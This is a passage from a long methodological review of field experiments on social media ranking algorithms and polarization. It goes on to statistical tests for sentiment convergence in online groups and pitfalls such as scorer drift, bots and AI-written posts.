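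Cunningham, a former economist and data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, makes a more quantitative criticism in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*. He puts the experiments' effects on affective polarization at less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a rise of 1.1 standard deviations in the United States over 40 years. But the experiments changed participants' feeds only briefly and did not change the feeds of their friends and family. After rough adjustments for these and other limitations, he estimates that the total effect of social media is 10 or 20 times larger than the experiments measured.

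Cunningham concludes that the results are consistent with social media having caused the entire rise in polarization. His figures would explain only part of it, because 0.03 multiplied by 10 or 20 is 0.3 or 0.6, which is between about a quarter and just over half of the 1.1 rise. He doubts that social media caused most of the rise, because polarization had been growing for 20 years before these platforms existed, it also grew among people without internet access, and other countries have not seen a similar increase.

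Facebook also changed its algorithm during the study, introducing temporary emergency measures after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the paper on chronological feeds did not account for this. They show that the measures reduced misinformation in the control group's feeds, so readers could give Facebook's ordinary algorithm too much credit for keeping it out. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News.

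This matters most for the comparison of feeds, which for part of the study compared a chronological feed with an emergency ranking that may have been milder than the usual one. It is less of a problem for the experiment on like-minded sources, because both groups had Facebook's ranking and the difference in like-minded content between them stayed fairly stable, except on two days when there was a technical fault.

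### Turning X's algorithm on and off

An algorithm's effects may persist after it is turned off, so Gauthier and colleagues tested both turning it on and turning it off. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

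Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic feed. About half of each group switched to the other feed. The table shows the effect of each switch, in standard deviations, compared with people who kept their original feed. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
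|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined (higher is more conservative) | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

People who turned the algorithm on were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off significantly changed people's well-being.

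If turning the algorithm off simply undid its effect, the combined attitudes would have moved 0.12 standard deviations in the liberal direction. They didn't, although this half of the experiment had three times as many participants. Based on the published estimates, the result differs from that prediction by about 2.9 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Posts by political activists made up 27% of the algorithmic feed and 21% of the chronological one, while posts by news organizations made up 11% and 27%, respectively. Over the seven weeks, people who turned the algorithm on followed more conservative accounts (by 0.17 standard deviations), particularly those of conservative activists. Users still follow these accounts after switching to the chronological feed. People who had used the algorithm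 for a long time had presumably found many of the accounts they followed through it, so they kept seeing posts from those accounts after turning it off.

On this view, the Meta experiments found nothing because they came too late. The same mechanism could explain why leaving a platform sometimes changes people when switching feeds does not, since someone who leaves also stops seeing the accounts they follow. Gauthier's team cites an experiment in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In a similar experiment in 2020, deactivation reduced support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

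The explanation is plausible but unproven. The people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the two groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much control they like to have over what they read. Opinions may also last without reinforcement from followed accounts, so someone who changes their mind about Ukraine might not change it back when the posts that persuaded them stop.

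Newly followed accounts also can't explain all of the Meta results. The Meta experiments attracted attention mainly because they found no effect on affective polarization (hostility between parties), and turning on the algorithm didn't change it on X either. The Meta studies may well have missed an earlier effect on policy opinions, but the X experiment gives no sign that they missed one on hostility, at least over seven weeks.

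The results also make it harder to separate homophily from the effects of ranking. If users follow accounts like themselves, an algorithm may have helped shape those choices.

### Five replacement rankings

X and Meta offered only a few ways to order a feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new ones, three of them chosen through a competition among researchers. The 9,386 American participants installed a browser extension that altered their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. Each participant saw either one of the new rankings or, in the control group, the platforms' own.

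The last column shows the change in an index of affective polarization, in standard deviations. The index combines warmth towards each party's voters with how comfortable people are having friends from each party.

| Ranking | What it did | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | −0.015 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, outrage and similar content | −0.042* |
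| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | −0.020 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 |
| Add News | Added news from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044* |

Taken together, the new rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues report that the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, though this change on its own was not significant at the usual 5% level. They compare this change to about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization.

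This evidence is encouraging but fragile. Affective polarization was one of ten main outcomes, and its result, about 2.2 standard errors from zero, would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing all ten. All five estimates point the same way, but this is weaker support than five independent results would be, because the researchers compared every ranking with the same control group. If that group happened to become slightly more polarized for some other reason, all five rankings would look beneficial.

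The effect resembles an earlier one. According to Stray's team, Levy (2021) asked people to subscribe to news outlets that challenged their views, and affective polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. But Piccardi and colleagues note that increasing exposure to the other party has raised polarization in some large field experiments and lowered it in others. Their own experiment reranked hostile posts for ten days and changed warmth towards the other party by about 2 points.

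The new rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. The ranking that moved toxic posts down changed well-being by only 0.003, with a standard error of 0.027, whereas hiding toxic posts for six weeks in the experiment described earlier worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations. The two experiments used different questionnaires, which may explain the difference, but people may also miss hostile posts less when they can still find them further down.

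The researchers also used surveys in participants' feeds to ask whether reading the platform that day made them feel angry, sad or disgusted. The new rankings did not significantly change the answers, possibly because few people responded.

The surveys could measure the effects of somewhat less than six months of treatment. The rankings started between early September and late October 2024, and the last survey took place in mid-January, about three to four months later. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used their phones still saw the platforms' own rankings there.

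In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and co-authors (2025) tested YouTube recommendations that create a filter bubble by mostly suggesting content that fits the user's existing views. They found that short-term exposure had limited effects on polarization. Stray and colleagues group this work with laboratory experiments on simulated platforms, whose findings may not apply to ordinary use. It is therefore weaker evidence than the field experiments about the effects of months of real use.

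### The results together

| Study | Platform | What changed | Duration | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | Chronological feed | 3 months | Polarization, knowledge and other attitudes | None detected |
| *Reshares on social media amplify political news* | Facebook | No reshared posts | 3 months | Political attitudes | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook | A third less like-minded content | 3 months | Eight political attitudes | None detected, with seven estimates within 0.03 SD of zero |
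| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | Policy and news attitudes | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| | | | | Affective polarization | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | The same | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit, X | Five new rankings | 6 months | Affective polarization | 0.03 SD lower |
| | | | | Well-being | None detected |
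| Liu and co-authors | YouTube (simulated) | Filter-bubble recommendations | Short-term | Polarization | Limited |

(SD stands for standard deviations.)

The null results of the Meta studies are compatible with the positive result of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. A change of 0.027 standard deviations is about the same size as some of the estimates that Nyhan's team could not distinguish from zero. Changing an adult's feed for a few months seems to change hostility between parties very little, whether or not the effect in a given study is statistically significant.

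### What an average leaves out

All of these effects are differences between averages, which can hide convergence. Suppose a new ranking changed the gardeners' scores from 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 to 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. The variance would fall from 4 to 0.4, but the result would count as null because the average would still be 5. The result would also count as null if the scores changed to 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which would raise the variance to 8.

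Researchers could use existing data from these experiments to check whether the ranking affects the spread of sentiment within a group. They would compare the spread among, say, Democrats who had the new ranking with the spread among Democrats who had the old one, and then do the same for Republicans. Because the experiments assign people to feeds at random, the spread should start out about the same under both rankings. A clear difference at the end is therefore evidence that the ranking caused it, provided that similar people dropped out under each.

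The experiment on like-minded sources was large enough to detect a small change in the spread of sentiment within groups. About 54% of its participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, so each group had more than 6,000 people. If their sentiment scores followed a bell curve, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 3.5% in the standard deviation. In the worked illustration, influence as strong as Facebook's emotional contagion experiment suggests would narrow the spread by 5 to 10%, although noise in individual scores would make such a change harder to detect.

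The studies' main results do not include this comparison, but some provide indirect evidence. Nyhan and colleagues found no change in ideological extremity. If they measured it, as is usual, by distance from the middle of the scale, people did not move towards or away from the middle on average. They also tested whether effects differed between people with different political views, and none of their 272 subgroup estimates was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. If the altered feed had pulled strong partisans and moderates towards a common level, it should have affected the two groups differently. This is modest evidence against convergence in political attitudes, but not against convergence in tone.

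Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for nearly all of the change caused by turning on X's algorithm, which would widen the gap between them and Democrats. Views about investigating Trump also seemed to change mostly among his more loyal supporters. If people who already held the strongest views moved furthest, opinions on that side became more spread out. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

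The Prosocial Ranking Challenge allows a more specific test. Its Diverse Approval ranking added posts from one pool shared by all users, while Add News matched posts to what each user had seen before. As in the gardeners' table, shared posts should make members' feeds more alike than matched posts do. Researchers could therefore compare how much tone varies within each party under the two rankings. The comparison would be imperfect because Diverse Approval also removed political posts, while Add News removed nothing.

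Stray and colleagues collected 1.2 million posts and comments that their participants wrote. These could show whether sentiment converged. A planned companion study will report their average toxicity, which would show whether people write less abusively with a different ranking. Testing for convergence would require a separate analysis of how much the posts vary, preferably using a measure of positive and negative tone.

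The other experiments provide less evidence on this point. The Facebook engagement results cover how often people clicked, reacted, commented and reshared, but not how positively they wrote. Gauthier's team recorded which accounts people followed and what appeared in their feeds, and surveyed their attitudes.

### What passes between users

These field experiments, like the Bluesky study, assigned individuals to different feeds. Nyhan's team altered the feeds of about 11,700 of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States, or about one in 20,000. If the participants were scattered at random, someone with 300 friends had about a 1.5% chance of having at least one friend with an altered feed.

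As with the exposure experiments, the total effect could therefore be larger if everyone's feed changed. How much larger depends on how strongly people respond to one another. Suppose a new ranking makes the posts people see one point more positive, and each person's tone moves by a share λ of any change in what they read. If only one person gets the new ranking, that person's tone rises by λ. If everybody gets it, they all write more positively, which makes their feeds more positive still. The total rise x then has to satisfy x = λ(1 + x), which gives

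x = λ / (1 − λ).

With λ = 0.1, the rise is 0.11 points instead of 0.10, so an experiment on individuals measures 90% of the effect. With λ = 0.5, the rise is 1 point instead of 0.5, so the experiment measures half. For this feedback to multiply an effect by ten, λ would have to be 0.9, far higher than the exposure experiments suggest. Most of Cunningham's factor of 10 or 20 would therefore have to come from other causes, such as years of exposure or a larger change in the feed.

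The formula leaves out the incentives of people who post. As on Bluesky, these stay almost the same when only a few users' feeds change. Iyer and Schroeder consider the incentive for politicians and publishers to produce divisive content potentially one of the largest effects of social media. Stray and colleagues also expect their rankings to have a larger effect if a whole platform adopts them, but acknowledge that they cannot estimate how much larger with their design.

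Experiments on individuals may measure convergence better than these limits suggest. In the worked illustration, a group's members all see the same average tone, so it doesn't affect the differences between them. The spread among people with a new ranking is therefore the same whether only they have it or the whole group does. This is only partly true of real users, who each follow different accounts. If a member's friends also became more alike, their posts would pull that member towards a narrower range of tones, and an experiment on scattered individuals would miss this.

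Researchers could instead give whole communities different rankings. Iyer and Schroeder say that nobody can randomly assign entire communities to use or avoid social media for long periods. Changing how a platform ranks posts within separate forums would be much easier. But members of a forum resemble one another, so each additional member adds less information than an unrelated person would. If differences between communities account for a fifth of the variation in sentiment, 20,000 people in 200 communities of 100 provide about as much information on average sentiment as 960 unrelated people. Detecting an average effect of 0.03 standard deviations would take more than 7,000 such communities, unless the researchers used members' earlier sentiment scores to remove much of the noise.

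Detecting convergence might take far fewer communities. The outcome would be the change in each community's variance, so lasting differences between communities' averages would not matter. If scores followed a bell curve and nothing else made the variances fluctuate, about 115 communities of 100 members would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in within-group variance. A real experiment would need more communities, because variances also change when members argue, lose interest or react differently to the same news.

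## Testing for convergence in a sentiment time series

Each candidate cause of convergence should produce a different pattern in a few years of posts from known accounts. The table shows the pattern expected from each cause acting alone.

| Cause | Group's average | Spread among current members | Synchrony | Spread in a fixed cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and turnover | May shift | Falls | Little change | No change |
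| Contagion | Steady if influence is mutual | Falls towards a floor | Rises, with members following those they read | Falls towards a floor |
| Rewards for fitting in | Moves to the rewarded tone | Falls | Little change | Falls |
| Common shock that hits everyone equally | Jumps, then returns | No change | Rises, with everyone moving at once | No change |
| Ranking change | May break at the launch date | May break in either direction | May change | Breaks at launch, among exposed users only |
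| Change in the scoring software | May jump | May fall or rise | May rise | Changes as it does across the platform |

The last column is the most useful, as long as both the users and the groups stay fixed. Redrawing the groups each month based on who follows whom reintroduces selection.

Several of these causes produce similar patterns. Contagion and rewards both narrow the spread of sentiment within the cohort, and only data on who read whom, or on which posts earned likes, could separate them. Contagion and common shocks both raise synchrony. Their timing should differ because contagion takes time to spread, but weekly averages can't show a delay of an hour. A ranking change may also work through contagion, by changing which posts people read and then imitate.

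Real shocks rarely affect everyone equally. Suppose a drought upsets only the two most cheerful of five gardeners, so that scores of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 become 2, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The variance drops from 4 to 1.84, then rises again when the rain returns.

### Three false alarms

The spread can also fall when nobody has changed. The commonest reason is probably that people start to post more. A member's posts vary from one to the next, and the software misreads some of them. Averaging over n posts divides this noise by n, so

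observed variance = true variance between members + noise variance per post / n.

Suppose the true variance between members of a group is 0.10 and the noise variance is 1.0 per post. With 5 posts per member, the observed variance is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. With 20 posts, it is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The observed variance halves because averaging more posts reduces the noise, even though the members' true sentiment has not converged. If the variance between large groups is 0.05, the intraclass correlation also rises, from 0.14 to 0.25, so it can't be used to distinguish lower noise from real convergence.

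Departures can have a similar effect. Five members with scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 have an average of 0 and a variance of 2. When the member at −2 leaves, the average rises to 0.5 and the variance falls to 1.25. The group looks happier and more united, even though the scores of the remaining four have not changed.

Regression to the mean, which may have affected the 18 Twitter communities, is harder to spot. If lasting differences between groups have a variance of 0.04 and temporary fluctuations add 0.01 in any given month, lasting differences make up 80% of that month's variance. Groups picked for scoring 0.5 above the platform's average will then score about 0.4 above it the next month, and groups picked at 0.5 below will score about 0.4 below. The gap between them shrinks from 1.0 to 0.8 even though no group's usual sentiment has changed.

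If the temporary variation is independent from month to month, the drift stops after one month. The same groups will still be at about 0.4 in the third and twelfth months, whereas real convergence would continue for longer.

The same thing happens to members within a group. With 5 posts each in the example above, only a third of the observed variance is real, so a member who scores 0.9 above the group's average one month will score about 0.3 above it the next. Other members will then have unusual months, so the observed variance stays at 0.30. The movement of extreme members towards the middle therefore doesn't show that the group is converging.

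### The analysis in order

A careful analysis would rule out these errors before asking about causes.

1. Define the groups before the period under study, for example from the previous six months of follows or memberships. If the study is about extreme groups, pick them on one month's scores and start measuring in the next.

2. Fix the cohort. This has a cost, because the people who stay for three years may be those who fitted in from the start. It helps to report separately how leavers' scores were moving before they left.

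3. Correct for noise. One way is to average each member's posts from odd and even days separately. If the noise on odd days is unrelated to the noise on even days, the covariance of the two averages across members estimates the true variance. In the example above, it would be about 0.10 with 5 posts or 20. Splitting by day is safer than splitting post by post, because posts from a single quarrel share a mood.

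4. Remove shared events and seasonal cycles. Subtracting the group's average each week removes whatever hit all members equally. This leaves the spread unchanged, but without it members who merely react to the same news may seem to influence each other. For uneven shocks such as the drought, leave out the affected weeks and see whether the narrowing survives. For seasonal cycles, compare each month with the same month a year earlier.

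5. Model how the spread changes over time, with one of the methods described below.

6. Compare the result with randomly assembled groups. These should consist of outsiders who write in the same language, post about as often and joined at about the same time. If they narrow just as much, the cause is probably something that affects the whole platform. Reshuffling the studied members among themselves is a weaker check. If W, the within-group variance, falls from 4 to 2 while the between-group variance stays at 1, the variance in large reshuffled groups also falls, from 5 to 3.

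7. Look for a dated algorithm change that reached only some users. Suppose the variance falls from 0.50 to 0.40 among exposed users and from 0.50 to 0.45 among the rest. The exposed users are at 80% of their starting value and the others at 90%, so the change accounts for a fall of about 11% (0.80/0.90 = 0.89).

The calculation in the last step assumes that exposed and unexposed users would otherwise have changed in the same way. This is plausible if the platform chose the exposed users at random, but doubtful if people chose their own feed. It is easier to believe if the two groups' spreads moved in parallel before the launch. Unexposed users may also read posts by exposed ones, which would make the effect look smaller. The launch date can be uncertain too, because a company can change a running system before or after it publishes the code.

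The noise correction also needs care when average sentiment changes. If software labels each post only as positive or negative, the noise variance is 0.25 per post for someone whose posts are half negative, but 0.09 for someone whose posts are 90% negative. A shock that makes everyone gloomier can therefore narrow the observed spread by itself.

### The consensus emergence model

Most regression models assume that the scatter around the fitted line stays constant. The consensus emergence model, which Lang, Bliese and de Voogt (2018) present in *Modeling consensus emergence in groups using longitudinal multilevel methods*, estimates how it changes. Each score is the sum of the group's trend, a lasting difference between the member and the group, and a residual for that occasion. The variance of the residual at time t is

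σ² × exp(2δt),

where σ² is its starting value and δ (delta) is roughly the proportional change in the standard deviation from one occasion to the next. A negative δ means that members are moving closer to the group's trend.

In an example from Lang, Bliese and Runge's *Detecting Consensus Emergence in Organizational Multilevel Data*, the standard deviation starts at 2.60 and δ is −0.06. The standard deviation therefore falls by about 6% between measurements, to 2.45 at the second and 2.31 at the third. To test for convergence, a researcher fits the model once with δ free and once with δ fixed at zero, then checks whether the free version fits significantly better.

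They also show that the intraclass correlation can mislead badly, falling even as group members come to agree more. In their invented data on ten work groups of five people, δ is −0.22 (p = 0.02), which means that the residual standard deviation shrinks by about a fifth from one measurement to the next. Yet the intraclass correlation falls from 0.11 to 0.02, because the variance between groups shrinks even faster, and then stays there.

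The model's first application used records from US Army companies during a major change in their core technology. Soldiers in the same company became more alike in job satisfaction. Simulations of a typical case suggested that a study needs about 20 groups, and a platform with thousands of forums has more than enough.

Posts create two difficulties that questionnaires mostly avoid. First, scoring noise ends up in the residual, and averaging over more posts reduces it. If members go from 5 posts a month to 20, δ will be negative even if their tone hasn't changed. Second, the basic model assumes that the lasting differences between members stay constant, so a negative δ could mean that members vary less around their own usual levels while the gloomiest and most cheerful members remain as far apart as before. A researcher could check this by estimating the lasting differences separately for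 the first and last years.

### The log t test

Economists similarly ask whether cities or countries are heading for the same level of prices or income. The log t test, from Phillips and Sul's *Transition Modeling and Econometric Convergence Tests* (2007), has three steps.

The researcher first divides each member's score by the group's average in the same period, and calculates Hₜ, the average squared distance of these ratios from 1. If all members have the same score, Hₜ is 0. The next step is to fit the line

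log(H₁/Hₜ) − 2 log(log(t + 1)) = a + b log t,

leaving out roughly the first 30% of the periods. The last is to test whether b is negative. If its t statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is below −1.65, the data contradict convergence at the 5% level.

The second term on the left is a penalty that grows slowly with time. If the spread does not change, H₁/Hₜ stays at 1, the penalty lowers the left side, and b is negative. The test's null hypothesis is convergence, so a short or noisy series may pass because it contains too little information to reject it.

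The variance of a group's sentiment scores can fall while the group splits into camps, so falling variance alone does not meet Phillips and Sul's criterion for convergence. Six members with scores of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 have a variance of 11.7. If the lower three settle at 2 and the upper three at 8, the variance falls to 9 and stays there. Their method includes a procedure for finding such "convergence clubs", which could be useful for forums with rival factions. When Phillips and Sul applied the method to the cost of living in 19 American metropolitan areas, they found no overall convergence.

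The test suits sentiment poorly, though, because it divides by the group's average, which can be close to zero on a scale that runs from negative to positive. A 0–10 scale avoids this, but a common shock that raises everyone's score then looks like convergence. If all five gardeners become two points more cheerful, their scores go from 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 to 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10, and Hₜ falls from 0.16 to 0.08 even though the variance is still 4.

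The test also checks whether members will end up at the same level. Given enough data, it should reject convergence in a group where contagion shrinks the differences between members but doesn't eliminate them. Phillips and Sul regard their framework as less natural for series without a lasting trend, and the sentiment of most communities returns to its usual level. The consensus emergence model, with a correction for noise, is the better choice.

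### Why prediction does not prove influence

Researchers who want to know who influences whom often use Granger causality. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past values improve predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. In the simplest version, the researcher fits

y(t) = a + b·y(t−1) + c·x(t−1) + error

and tests whether c differs from zero. Here y might be one member's weekly sentiment, and x that of someone they follow.

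The name is misleading, because c will also differ from zero if x only reacts faster to the same events. If one forum discusses the news in the morning and another in the evening, the first forum's tone will predict the second's even if no one reads both. Shalizi and Thomas showed that hidden traits shared by friends can have the same effect. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes both problems as nearly ubiquitous in studies of contagion in social networks.

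Pellert and colleagues found that the tone of Austrian tweets ran a day behind the mood reported by a newspaper's readers. In a version of the analysis that included accounts with up to 100,000 followers, shifting the series by a day raised the correlation from 0.71 to 0.90. A researcher who ran a Granger test on these series might well conclude that the newspaper's readers set the mood of Twitter. Pellert and colleagues suggest instead that the news took longer to reach Twitter's wider audience.

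*#IStandWithPutin versus #IStandWithUkraine* (2022) applied this kind of test to tweets about the war in Ukraine. The researchers weighted tweets by the estimated chance that their author was not a bot, so they could measure human sentiment without labeling each account. They also removed the daily cycle from the series for bot activity and human sentiment. The two were still significantly and positively related. Bots may have influenced people, but news from the front could also have affected both.

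A Granger test provides better evidence against contagion than for it. If friends' past tone doesn't help predict a user's current tone, strong contagion at that time scale is less likely. A positive result needs support from an experiment or another source of change in what people read that is unrelated to their mood, such as rain in other cities where their friends live.

### How well scores match surveys

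All of these methods assume that the scores measure sentiment accurately. *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (Garcia, Pellert and colleagues, 2021) compared 1.5 billion British tweets with a weekly survey of about 2,000 people from June 2019 to June 2021. Men wrote nearly two thirds of the tweets whose author's gender was known, so the researchers gave each gender equal weight. They registered their predictions before the later data existed. The table shows the weekly correlations for the earlier period, then the later one.

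| Survey answer | Word list | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sad | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.64, 0.65 |
| Scared | 0.78, 0.47 | 0.79, 0.30 |
| Happy | 0.30, 0.04 | 0.58, 0.55 |

These numbers are better than they may look, because even parallel weekly polls of support for Joe Biden correlated at only 0.66 during the 2020 American election campaign. But positive words barely tracked happiness in the later period, which is a serious problem for any sentiment score that subtracts negative words from positive ones.

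Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, found that across 1,208 American counties, people were *less* satisfied with their lives where tweets had more positive words (a correlation of −0.21). Three words, "lol", "love" and "good", made up about a quarter of the positive words, and people used them more in poorer places. Removing these three words changed the correlation with reported happiness from −0.13 to 0.13. Models trained on the language of whole sentences or people did better and gave correlations in the expected direction.

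Large language models can also track emotions over time. In *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters*, Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the timelines of British Twitter users and had it answer established questionnaires. Its answers correlated strongly with representative surveys for several emotions at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

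Sentiment scores matched well-being much less closely for individuals. Among the 2,321 Facebook users Jaidka and colleagues also examined, scores from the positive word list correlated with well-being at 0.04, and even those from the trained models stayed below 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, well-being accounts for about 6% of the variance in scores, so halving the variance in members' well-being would reduce the variance of their scores by only about 3%.

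This matters less to a researcher who cares only about tone, but even then a score may describe someone other than the writer. Garcia and colleagues found that tweets with sad words were 75% more likely than others to refer to a third person. They suggest that users partly report the emotions of people around them, which would help explain why sentiment on Twitter tracks the emotions of a population its users don't represent. This complicates tests for convergence, because members who all write about the same grieving family will have similar scores even if their own feelings differ.

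### When the scorer drifts

Scores in a time series must also mean the same thing in the last month as in the first, but a fixed classifier can become less accurate as language changes. Bansal and Gangwani (2025), in *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models*, tested three fixed sentiment classifiers on 12,279 labelled posts. Accuracy fell by as much as 23.4% at the peak of the early pandemic and 15.6% in the week of the 2020 American election. Those are the worst cases, and the standardized effect was small, but they occurred when a researcher would be looking for a shock to sentiment.

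A decline in a classifier's accuracy can look like convergence. Suppose a classifier labels posts positive or negative and gets 90% right, with errors equally likely in both directions. A member whose posts are all positive then scores 90% positive, and one whose posts are all negative scores 10%, so a true difference of 100 points shrinks to 80. If accuracy drops to 80%, the difference shrinks to 60. The measured variance between members, after correction for noise, falls by 44%, even though the sentiment of their posts hasn't changed. Tracking the same members throughout doesn't prevent this, but differences between outsiders scored by the same classifier should shrink too, so comparing the groups can help detect the problem.

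Retraining keeps a classifier accurate but changes the measure. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) followed a classifier that predicted engagement with questions on the Stack Exchange forums. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score fell from 0.76 to below 0.45 within a year, while the score of a version retrained every quarter fell much less. Sentiment may change more slowly than what people engage with, but a researcher who retrains a sentiment classifier should rescore the whole archive with the new version, or each retraining could leave a break in the series.

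Commercial language models can change without the researcher doing anything. In September 2025, Facchini (2026, *Auditing a Moving Target*) had four models decide whether to invest in startups, then repeated the test a year later. By then, providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the channel the audit used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities was only about four fifths as large as before. The audit covered investment decisions, but there is no evidence that sentiment labels are exempt from such changes.

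Researchers have several partial remedies for changes in the scoring model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends recording the model's version and the prompt. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that a model with public weights stays fixed if researchers run a known version themselves. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) proposes setting aside a sample of texts at the start and rescoring it regularly, so that any change in the labels must come from the scorer. Rescoring the same texts can't detect changes in how people write, so researchers also need fresh human labels from each period.

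### Bots and AI-written posts

Even if sentiment is scored perfectly, bots can make a group appear to converge. Suppose sentiment across a forum's members has a variance of 4, and bots that all write in the forum's average tone join until they make up 40% of accounts. The variance falls to 2.4, even though the humans have not changed. A fixed cohort of established human members would not show this drop, provided the researcher can recognize the bots.

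That is a big proviso. *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026), a study of how the mix of contributors affects the reliability of sentiment data, uses figures from a Twitter sample in which automated accounts made up 43% of accounts and wrote 52% of posts. It also warns that bot detection involves substantial error. The share in any particular forum could be far lower, and it matters for a trend only if it changes.

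AI-written posts from real members are harder to deal with because they also affect a fixed cohort. If software wrote a tenth of every member's posts in a single tone, the true variance between members would fall by 19%. Contagion would produce the same fall in the worked illustration at λ = 0.1, the upper figure from Facebook's experiment. If a tenth of the members used the software for everything they wrote, the variance would fall by at most 10%, and it could rise if the software's tone was far from the group's.

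Reddit looks more like the second case. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) searched 51 large Reddit forums from 2022 to 2024 for machine-written text. They found little overall, often concentrated among a few users, though it reached 8.5% of the longer comments in r/teenagers in February 2023. The text had a warm, appreciative tone typical of AI assistants. To be cautious, they counted only texts of at least 250 tokens (word fragments) that the detector was almost certain about, so the true share was probably higher. This excluded short comments, which are most of what people write.

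More recent evidence is mixed. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that nearly 25% of sampled web pages contained AI-written text by August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The same may not hold for forum posts, because companies have more reason to automate web pages. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined 223,775 comments from 149 Reddit communities. Machine-written comments grew no faster in communities where people seek information than in the others, and by one detector's estimate they fell by 5.7% relative to the other communities. The comparison can't exclude a rise that affected all communities equally.

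There is better evidence that AI makes writing more uniform in style. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had language models polish human-written texts, and the variance in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50%. This variance also fell among 318,490 Reddit stories after ChatGPT's release, and a Granger test linked the decline to the share of stories that a detector attributed to AI.

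The Granger result is the weakest part of this evidence. The test used 20 months of past values from each of two 83-month series, which left only 63 usable months for estimating about 40 coefficients. The rewriting experiment is much more convincing because the researchers compared each text with its rewritten version.

Texts of uniform complexity can still differ in sentiment. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three language models revise 86 student essays from 2021. The models pushed the essays in a common direction but roughly doubled the use of both positive and negative language. The effect on a sentiment score depends on the formula. If 4% of a text's words are positive and 2% are negative, doubling both raises the difference from 2 percentage points to 4, which would exaggerate differences between writers. The ratio (P − N)/(P +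 N), which Bollen and colleagues used for tweets, stays at 0.33.

Researchers could test for the effect of AI editing by tracking the complexity of posts alongside their sentiment. If both become more uniform, in random groups as well as real ones and mainly after late 2022, AI editing is a plausible cause. Convergence in records that end before then needs another explanation. If AI is responsible, the members' posts really have become more alike, but the members need not have influenced one another or changed in any way except how they write.

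### Limits on data

Some of these checks require data that outsiders can't easily get. Rescoring an archive, for example, requires the original text. *SURGE* (2026), a collection of sentiment series about public events, used the open model Qwen3-32B to score posts and had people check 3,000 of them. It describes a plan to release the derived data under an open licence, but the text remains subject to each platform's terms. Another team that suspects that the scorer has drifted may therefore have to collect the posts again, and some will no longer be available.

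Missing posts can create a false trend. Garcia and colleagues analysed only tweets that were still available in July 2021. This respected users' decisions to delete tweets and excluded many accounts that Twitter had suspended, including bots. But older posts have had more time to disappear. If people mostly delete their angriest posts, the early months of an archive will look calmer and more uniform than they were, which could hide real convergence. Collecting posts as they appear avoids this problem, but researchers have to start years before the analysis.

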